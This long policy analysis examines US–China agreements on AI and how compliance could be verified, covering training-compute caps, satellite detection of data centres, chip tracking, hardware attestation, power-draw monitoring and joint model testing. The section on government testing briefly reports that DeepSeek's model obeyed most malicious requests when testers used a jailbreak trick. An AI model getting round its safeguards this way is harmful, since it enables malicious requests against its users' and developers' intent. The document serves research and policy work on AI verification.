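Greenhouse gases do their damage slowly. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. If one country secretly misses its target for a year, the others lose little and have time to respond. A rival that secretly trained a much more capable AI model for a year might gain an advantage that is hard to reverse, so an agreement that can be corrected only every five years would be too slow.

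Outsiders can also use fuel statistics, satellites and air measurements to estimate a country's emissions without its government's help. In 2025 the American government asked UNEP to remove data about the United States from its report, and UNEP refused, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The estimates aren't perfect. In 2012 researchers found that China's national and provincial energy statistics implied 2010 totals that differed by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as Japan emitted. An error that large matters for climate policy, but it doesn't leave any country defenceless. Outsiders can tell far less about what a data centre's chips are computing.

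A country that burns more coal than it promised saves money, but the extra emissions don't help it fight. The United States complained that China would gain factories under Kyoto. With AI, each government also has to consider whether a rival's gains could help that rival win a war, so Grieco's warning about relative gains applies much more strongly.

An AI agreement is easier than a climate agreement in one respect, because it depends on fewer countries. A climate agreement needs dozens of large emitters to cut emissions, whereas most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. Neither country can therefore leave the work to others, but either can make the agreement worthless by withdrawing.

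## What do theory and history predict for AI?

An agreement on AI might have to cover very different things, from data centers to files that fit on a portable drive. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI as a whole to fall in their "dead zone", where rivals struggle to tell military from civilian uses and consider inspections too dangerous. They think the signs of a system's purpose will lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need to see its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. The prospects for verification vary more when the parts of AI are considered separately.

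### Where each part of AI fits

The table grades each part of AI on Vaynman and Volpe's two measures. The grades are judgements, because their data leave out components such as chips.

| Part of AI | Can a rival tell what it is for? | How widely do states and companies use it? | Main obstacle to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No, but inspectors can count them | Widely | Missing chips, and secrets at the sites that hold them |
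| Large training clusters | Easy to find, but hard to see what they compute | At few sites, each with many uses | Protecting secrets |
| Algorithms and training data | No | Widely | Both detection and secrecy |
| Model weights | No | Widely | Both, because copies are easy to hide |
| Use after training | Rarely | Almost everywhere | Both |

Daley places training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a large fixed installation, like a silo. But it can serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, much as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector checking the size of one training run might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

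Rivals can avoid part of the detection problem by writing a rule that applies regardless of purpose. If a compute threshold covers every training run, inspectors only have to measure each run's size, not determine whether it produces a chatbot or a targeting system. Coe and Vaynman's hypothetical ban on all motor vehicles would work the same way. But such a rule also restricts or exposes a lot of harmless commercial work.

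A rule on training also does little about models that already exist. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that many more people can run a model than can build one. They estimate that the computing power to build many frontier systems costs around $100 million, while a single use might cost a few cents. Software and data are easy to copy and steal, and American laws restricting algorithms could conflict with free speech. Daley adds that developers can give a finished model new abilities by letting it compute for longer when it answers, with no new training run for a rival to notice.

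For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. A promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, for example, would not require inspectors in data centres, but the victim could respond only after the damage was done.

### How beliefs about the race change the bargain

Inspections only help if both sides want a deal. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size and promise not to carry out undeclared ones. This would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting how far either could go. He thinks both might want it if they expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from a rushed effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

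A simple example with invented numbers shows why the expected length of a lead matters. Suppose the first state to make a secret advance gains G points, and its rival loses L points from the surprise and the rush to catch up. Advance warning cancels both. A state that puts its own chance of being first at q prefers warning if

qG < (1 − q)L, or q < L/(G + L).

If leads are temporary, G might be 2 and L might be 4. Each state then wants warning unless it puts its chances of being first above two-thirds. If the winner gets a permanent monopoly, G and L might both be 20, and a state wants warning only if it puts its chances below one half. Two optimistic rivals, each 60 per cent sure of being first, would agree to warn each other in the first case and refuse in the second.

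Even in the first case, the warning is worth only 0.4 points to each of them. They would reject a limit on development that set them back by more than that, unless it also reduced another danger, such as accidents.

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar argument using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people who don't know their future position will choose rules that protect the worst off. A state that is unsure whether it will win an AI race may want rules that protect the loser. As it becomes more confident of winning, it will want fewer rules, or rules that keep others out of the race.

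Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States, as the leader in AI, should reject arms control. They say China wants it because China is behind in advanced models and hardware and would benefit if everyone slowed down. They also expect China to cheat while American law forces American companies to comply. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

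This argument is strongest if a lead of a few years is enough to win permanently. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, which by itself suggests a shrinking lead. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, but the strict export controls they recommend would require governments to track much of the hardware that inspections or caps would cover.

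Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that early American nuclear policy aimed to lock in the country's advantage. They add that limits came only after the gap had narrowed. A state that is behind may also refuse limits. Vaynman and Volpe think China is unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. China might still accept warning, which would leave it free to keep catching up.

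Parity may not be enough to make rivals accept limits on AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that once both superpowers could retaliate after any nuclear attack, an extra warhead was worth little, which made limits easier to accept. Nobody knows whether further improvements in AI will also come to matter less. If each improvement keeps bringing a military advantage, even equal rivals will have reason to race.

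### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that attempts to solve one verification problem in AI can make another worse:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts their access.
2. With less access, its rival is less sure that it is complying.
3. Officials and politicians in the rival country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of verification.
4. The stricter standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

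AI can speed up this loop. Better software may find an illegal training run that human analysts would miss, but it can also extract secrets from seemingly harmless compliance records. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. If a rival combined them with data on electricity use, hiring and publications, it might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI systems could find in records its rival has stored. Better monitoring technology can therefore make a deal harder to reach.

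Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means separating the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. The monitoring system itself should reveal as little as possible beyond whether the state is complying, because a promise by inspectors to ignore anything else they see would not be enough. The inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would also have to test how much secret information inspectors could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers.

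The 1987 missile treaty placed an X-ray scanner at a Soviet factory gate, an early example of this approach. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device from that treaty, which measured neutrons to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. They point out that AI has no comparable physical test for whether a system will cause harm. Measuring the size of a training run is simpler, but Daley admits that nobody knows whether it can be made filterable against a hostile state. No monitoring system can stop a rival from learning the same secrets through ordinary spying.

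The loop is a plausible hypothesis, but Daley doesn't measure how strong it is. Political leaders have sometimes broken similar loops. In the 1970s American officials accepted verification that left some doubt as "adequate", and in 1986 Soviet leaders overruled a general who feared what inspectors would see.

### Seven predictions

The theories and the historical record suggest seven predictions about the rules that the United States and China will accept on AI.

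| Prediction | Why expect it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification comes before limits | Warning costs a state less freedom than a limit | The two countries limit AI development or use before they agree to exchange warnings |
| Bilateral deals come before universal ones | A few states can agree first and others can join later | Universal texts come first |
| Political commitments come before treaties | Abbott and Snidal: sovereignty costs and uncertainty favour soft law | Either country accepts a treaty on AI before the two make political commitments to each other |
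| Rules exempt national security | Coe and Vaynman: inspections can expose military secrets | Both accept a rule that covers their military AI |
| Inspectors are national, not international | Abbott and Snidal: outside authority over security is costly | Either admits an international body's inspectors to a frontier laboratory or data centre |
| Leaving is easy | States want a way out if a rival cheats or the technology changes | Both accept limits that they cannot leave for many years |
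| Rules are stricter for others than for the leaders | Gruber and Drezner: strong states can impose terms or act alone | A leader accepts limits as strict as those it places on others |

### The record to December 2026

The prediction that notification comes before limits is right for AI development but wrong for its use. The incident channel of September 2026 came before any limit on training, but Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Addressing use first fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour before capability. The channel is weaker than the warning Daley has in mind, because it covers incidents and doesn't require either country to announce a training run in advance.

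BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had gone further in Shenzhen by agreeing on minimum guardrails for AI. No published text appears to define these guardrails, so it is unclear whether they limit anything.

The prediction about bilateral deals failed, because the Bletchley Declaration and two General Assembly resolutions came before the first AI commitment between Washington and Beijing. Limiting the prediction to practical arrangements, such as the incident channel, would save it only by adjusting it to fit the evidence. Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less among many states suggests one reason it failed, but a simpler reason is that the universal texts committed states to very little.

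Every agreement between the United States and China on AI has been a political commitment. The Council of Europe convention is a partial exception to the expected order, because the United States signed it two months before Biden and Xi made their nuclear promise but has not ratified it.

National security exemptions appear in the convention but not in the political commitments, two of which are specifically about military decisions. So the prediction holds only for binding texts. The two powers have so far accepted legally binding AI texts and texts that restrict military use, but no legally binding text that restricts military use. The planned rules on autonomous weapons could be the first.

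The record contains little evidence about inspectors, because neither country has agreed to any. Easy exit is also weak evidence, since states that choose political commitments get it almost automatically. The predictions overlap, so several of the correct ones may reflect a single preference for soft agreements.

The United States fits the last prediction well. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened controls on China's access to chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw this as a test of the improved relationship. Export controls suit the leading country because they don't need the other country's consent. China fits less well, since its rules for its own AI developers are stricter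 than anything it has proposed for other countries.

### Could these theories explain any outcome?

Anyone making these predictions in December 2026 already knows most of the evidence, so the successes deserve less weight than if the predictions had been made in 2023. Defenders of a flexible theory can also explain away its failures by deciding how burdensome a rule was only after seeing whether a great power accepted it.

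Emery-Xu and colleagues run this risk when they say there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They discount the Biological Weapons Convention as a counterexample because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because such weapons had little military use. They also discount the 1972 treaty on missile defences because the United States left it once the technology began to look workable.

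The claim that Britain gave up little by renouncing biological weapons isn't just hindsight, because British analysts had judged beforehand that the weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Washington naval treaty of 1922 is harder to dismiss as a small sacrifice, because the battleships it limited were then a central measure of naval power.

Future events offer a fairer test. If the United States and China agree on anything about training in the next few years, we should expect advance notice of large runs to come before a cap, and military runs to be exempt. A change in who leads would be even more informative. If China overtook the United States and then lost interest in global rules while Americans began to ask for them, that would strongly support the view that these positions depend on who is ahead. If neither position changed, principle or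 domestic politics would be the better explanation.

### Are three fields enough?

Arms control, internet governance and climate policy are a small sample, and they are famous partly because the great powers fought over them. The cases also aren't independent, since the US Senate and many of the same governments were involved in all three.

This objection applies less to the data from Vaynman and Volpe, who did not choose cases because they were memorable. But few of their episodes are in the dead zone, and none concerns computing hardware. Fujimoto and Benz rely mostly on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which they chose for clarity. They acknowledge that comparisons with telecommunications standards or chemical weapons treaties could lead to other conclusions.

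Banking and aviation might offer more hopeful precedents. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that central bankers in Europe and America have brought their rules on bank capital closer together without giving up national control. The United States also influences aviation safety abroad by refusing entry to airlines that don't meet its standards. Regulators might likewise bar AI products that don't meet theirs. AI's military uses make these examples less reliable guides, because a rival country's safer banks and airlines don't threaten anyone.

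AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that would remain even if researchers studied more old treaties. Fujimoto and Benz stress that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. The companies' role could make agreements easier to enforce, since a government can fine a company but not a foreign state. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last, because governments that realise how far they lag behind the companies may start building powerful systems themselves.

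## Which agreements on computing power could be checked at a price rivals would accept?

An agreement on computing power could require as little as a list of large data centres or as much as a halt to all large training runs. The more it requires, the more access a rival needs to check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs are the chips that most developers use for AI). They divided inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that a country has hidden. Most of the proposals concentrate on chips that are already monitored. But a government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues pointed out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

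The table orders seven kinds of agreement from the least access to the most. The last column is a judgement based on published research.

| Agreement | What a rival learns | Who reveals it | What else could leak | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting large sites | Number and rough size of data centres | Nobody: satellites and other intelligence | Little | In use |
| Declaring chips and sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Owners and cloud companies | Location of sensitive computing | Possible now, but hard to prove complete |
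| Tracking new chips | Where each new chip goes | Chipmakers and buyers | Customers and shortages | Feasible at a few big factories, but not yet set up |
| Notice of large training runs | Size and timing of a run | The developer's government | How fast a laboratory is moving | Notice possible now, checking only partial |
| Attesting to chip use | Whether declared work explains what the chips did | The chips, or devices beside them | Code, data and weights, if security fails | Designs and laboratory tests |
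| Inspecting sites | Whether equipment matches the declaration | Foreign or international inspectors | Layout, security and other users | Familiar from arms control, untried for AI |
| Capping or halting runs | Whether any run breaks the limit | All of these | All of these | Halt possible at known sites; cap needs better attestation |

### What satellites can count

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment can reveal it. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts often use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on a building that small. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

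Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. They rely on a single program that classifies satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10 MW site will hold more computing power each year.

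The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate data centres that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government could find more, because Epoch looked only for the largest sites. Epoch could also trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

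Counting computing sites from outside exposes almost no secrets and needs no agreement. The counts would be more dependable, though, if states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and Russia did in New START.

### How much training fits in a hidden site

Ten thousand H100-class chips can do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak.

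Published treaty proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows the smallest site that could exceed each limit in 90 days.

| Limit on a run | Chips needed | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | Not reliably |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes |

A cheat could use fewer chips for longer. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ in about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site of that size would be difficult, but they can't rule it out.

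Detection also gets harder as algorithms improve. If developers learned to build the same model with a thirtieth of the computation, a run that once needed 320,000 chips would need about 11,000. The parties would have to lower the limit to keep covering the same capabilities, and a smaller site could then break it. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks. Under a lower limit, inspectors can keep monitoring the chips they already monitor, though they will have more sites to visit. To find a hidden site, however, they would have to pick out one container or ordinary building rather than an industrial plant. The world may have only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but it has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of other commercial buildings that use as much power as the smallest of these.

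*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres.

### Declaring chips and tracking new ones

Much of the information for a declaration already exists, because cloud companies record which chips a customer uses and for how long in order to bill for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and rated these records "currently deployable". Governments have also asked for reports. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report very large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has its own reporting threshold. But Ansari found that neither the United States nor the European Union had an independent way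 to check the figures companies reported.

A state that declares its data centres shows a rival where its valuable computers are, and the rival could bomb them in a war. Baker and colleagues consider this risk tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They regard a list of data centres as much less sensitive than the models and code inside them.

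To check that the list stays complete, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre and later confirm that a random sample were still there. Very few companies make the necessary parts and machines. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips and does most of the specialised packaging for AI chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes tracking feasible today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips and governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't track.

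The analysis leaves out law, commerce, sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other, which are the hardest issues for these two rivals. The companies are all in the United States or in places that work closely with it. Washington can use them to restrict China, but China would have to trust their records to learn how many chips American laboratories had bought. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. China also makes AI chips at home, with Huawei among the designers and SMIC as the main manufacturer, so the United States would want access to Chinese factories in return. Tracking new chips would not locate the millions already sold.

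Licences issued under American export controls record who is buying chips. As Ansari explains, the controls rest on the assumption that officials can confirm who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a middleman diverts it through a third country, and stop a banned customer from renting similar chips in the cloud. The controls by themselves provide none of these abilities. They also give China no information about the United States, so they cannot verify a mutual agreement.

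Checks on exported chips could still be part of a bargain. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers used their chips, the United States could replace some sweeping bans with narrower rules and American companies could sell more. China would then get something in return for accepting the checks. But it would probably resist checks that American companies built into the chips. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

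Nvidia would struggle to prove this to a suspicious government because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Americans would have the same problem checking a Huawei chip.

### Giving notice of a large run

Daley's proposal for advance notice of large training runs would mainly reveal how fast each side's laboratories were progressing. Neither side needs new technology to send notice, but it would be hard for either to tell whether the other had left a run unreported.

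Counting sites helps a little. If a country's largest site had 50,000 H100-class chips, that site would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a rival would know it had some time. Developers may be able to shorten the wait by combining several sites. A site with 320,000 chips could finish in three months, so a rival would want evidence of what those chips were doing.

### Proving what the chips did

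Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that they probably could after five years of serious effort. The developer should be able to prove compliance without showing its models to anyone. The procedure they propose works roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each piece of work. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the data but will not match if anyone later changes them.
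2. The rival receives the codes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. The rival picks some codes at random, and the developer sends the matching data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, re-run the work, test it against the rules, and release only the verdict.

Checking a small random sample of records can be enough to detect false ones. If one record in a thousand is false, the chance that 3,200 random checks catch at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent, however many records there are in total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives this example.

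**Attestation by the chips.** Many AI chips already have some of the features needed to attest to what they run. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software. With confidential computing, it can process private data without exposing them and then sign a statement of which program it ran. Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the companies that have built or announced versions. These features could give the most exact evidence because the computation happens on the chip.

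Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions would stop a determined state, since researchers with small budgets have defeated similar protections before. Companies can fix some flaws with new software, but not those in the hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some proposals would add a secure meter that counts a chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meter would take another four years to spread widely enough.

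Devices placed on the network rather than in the chip avoid much of this trouble. Harack and colleagues think companies could design, build and install some simple ones within months. Older factories could make them, possibly with both countries watching.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It turns all the traffic into hashes, a kind of cryptographic commitment, and sends only the hashes to the rival. A passive optical splitter lets the data centre's owner watch the line to the rival and confirm that it carries nothing else. Neither country has to trust a processor the other made. The researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

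Nobody has yet used the device in a data centre. It is meant only to stop the results of secret work from leaving, so it would not directly detect the work itself. Guards would have to make sure the results had no other way out of the building.

Training draws power in a different pattern from other work, which a sensor can detect. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Its accuracy fell against some attempts to disguise training, though an extra test recovered most of the loss.

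In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own readings, which is cheaper than adding a new sensor. They collected more than 1,400 records covering over 100 hours. But Gargiulo and Kulp object that the operator controls the software that reports those readings and could falsify them.

Both of those methods have to learn what training looks like, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In a test that switched between permitted work and hidden training, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes, half of them within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording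 closely.

Kimpson also tested only one chip, running a model far smaller than any frontier system. Recognising the type of work is easier than measuring its amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator could hide, but the limit is much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

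Inspectors could check declared work by re-running it, but an honest repeat can give a slightly different answer because AI chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. A cheat could therefore blame rounding for a real discrepancy. According to *DiFR* (2025), exact matching is simple when the model, software and hardware stay the same, but inspectors are likely to need statistical comparisons across mixed systems.

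*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a repeat of an AI computation can match the original to the last bit if the operator records the exact software, the type of chip, and how many requests the chip handled together. A program running on ordinary processors reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip, so an inspector would not need to own the same hardware. The exceptions were a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

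Those two projects dealt with inference. To check training, inspectors would re-run random segments of it and see whether they got nearly the same model. Baker and colleagues list detecting faked training records among the problems researchers still have to solve.

The pieces are at very different stages of development, and nobody has shown them working together on a large cluster against a state that wants to cheat. If they did work, they would come close to separating evidence from secrets, which Daley thinks an AI agreement needs to do.

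### Inspectors and insiders

Someone has to check that nobody has tampered with the sensors or run an extra cable. Inspectors could count the chips in a sample of racks, examine seals and cameras, and compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They would see less sensitive information than an inspector at an army base, as long as the data centre did nothing secret. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment.

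The two powers would probably want to exempt military data centres, which would leave all the computing power inside them unchecked. They could declare and limit the total size of the exempt sites, but each would still have to trust that the other's military wasn't using them for a forbidden run.

Staff can report violations that technical monitoring misses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A secret project would need fewer people, but any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as the methods closest to ready, because both have long been used elsewhere and need no new technology. It is unclear how well these methods would work. An engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could go to prison, and a government would choose its staff for loyalty. Such projects will also need fewer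 people as AI takes over more engineering.

### Capping or halting runs

A cap on training compute depends on all three of Koopmanschap and Barten's tasks, and a lower cap requires more accurate monitoring. Suppose inspectors monitor a million H100-class chips in one country and can account for 95 per cent of their computation. The other 5 per cent is equivalent to the output of 50,000 chips, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is well below a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which this monitoring could support, but 16 times a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, for which it could be useless.

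Halting all work at a known site is easier to check than capping it, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses a halt as a fallback. If inspectors couldn't be sure that a group of chips was doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Existing AI services could otherwise continue.

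Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback, shutting the chips down, when they call the monitoring of known chips solvable. This works technically but could be enormously disruptive, because the chips that train new models also run services that companies and governments use every day. The country with more chips would lose more of these services. A shutdown would also make hidden chips more valuable, since their owner would be the only one still training.

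With the methods available in 2026, the United States and China could accept counting each other's sites, declaring their large civilian ones and giving notice of large runs. None of this would expose a model or require a new chip. Neither country could be sure that the other had given notice of every large run, but both might tolerate that as long as a missed notice was not a disaster. If they also wanted to limit the size of runs, a limit around 10²⁷ FLOP would be the most realistic, because breaking it quickly would take a site too large to hide easily. Limits of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would require inspectors to search for a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and to know almost exactly what all other chips were doing.

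### Why research is harder to limit than hardware

Better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware, so supporters of a long halt also want to restrict some AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogued 28 ways to check such restrictions, without settling which research to ban. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed a halt, but says plainly that verification would be difficult.

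The main problem is that research can need very little equipment. Earlier work by Peter Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s draw about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. A ban on research would also be harder to write than a limit on chips, because inspectors can agree on what counts as an H100 but would often disagree about whether an experiment was likely to advance frontier AI.

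Some features of AI research would help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. That wouldn't stop secret research, but it would make the results harder to use at scale. Few people can advance the frontier, probably only tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because companies and investors would obey the law, but calls the figure speculative.

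Scher puts the most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for detecting secret projects. International search warrants are another option, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections are a precedent, though they have never been used. Companies that declared their research could let an AI system read all their code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations. But this would expose their most valuable secrets to a system that a rival government had helped design. A government that would accept a count of its chips could easily refuse that kind of access.

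Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any such agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any staff who could report it.

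## Which agreements on testing models could rivals accept?

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so some governments also test the models themselves. An agreement on testing could involve no more than a shared manual, or it could let foreign inspectors work with an unreleased model. The table ranks five kinds of agreement by how much each would reveal about a country's capabilities. The order is a judgement, and incident notification is the hardest to place because one alert could reveal very little or expose a secret model.

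| Agreement | What a rival learns about capability | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Almost nothing | Common practices in a network without China |
| Joint tests of public models | Little that it couldn't find out alone | Three exercises, none with China |
| Incident notification | What one system did, and perhaps that it exists | A US–China channel with no definition of an incident |
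| Exchange of results on unreleased models | How far ahead or behind the other side is | Between close allies |
| Access to unreleased models | Strengths, weaknesses and, if security fails, the weights | For a developer's own government and close allies |

### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI, but China is not a member. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

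The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It announced a new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The new name suits the American government, which had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Members agree on how to measure a model but remain free to decide what to do about the result.

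The network has published the results of three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had released, and found that small differences in method could change the scores.

In the second exercise, testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to measure how well models follow safety rules in ten languages, including Mandarin (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the AI programs that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders.

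The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Participants tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). They were more interested in the methods than in the models' scores. They found that settings such as the number of attempts affected success, and that testers had to read an agent's logs to learn whether it had failed at the task or struggled with a broken tool. UK AISI lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

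These exercises are a modest precedent for rivals. If allied institutes get different scores from the same public model, two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on many details before either could rely on the other's results. But the exercises revealed almost nothing, so the transparency–security trade-off can't explain why China took no part.

The United States already tests Chinese models without China's cooperation. In September 2025 CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI could run these tests on its own because DeepSeek publishes its weights. China can test American open models in the same way, but the strongest American models run only on their developers'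 services, which generally exclude Chinese users. A joint exercise on open models would not require either country to reveal secrets. But it could easily turn into a contest over whose models were safer, and the DeepSeek report already read partly like an attempt to show that American models were.

### Early access for a developer's own government

Governments have found it much easier to get access to their own companies' unreleased models. In 2024 the American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later that year it worked with the British institute to test a model from each company before release.

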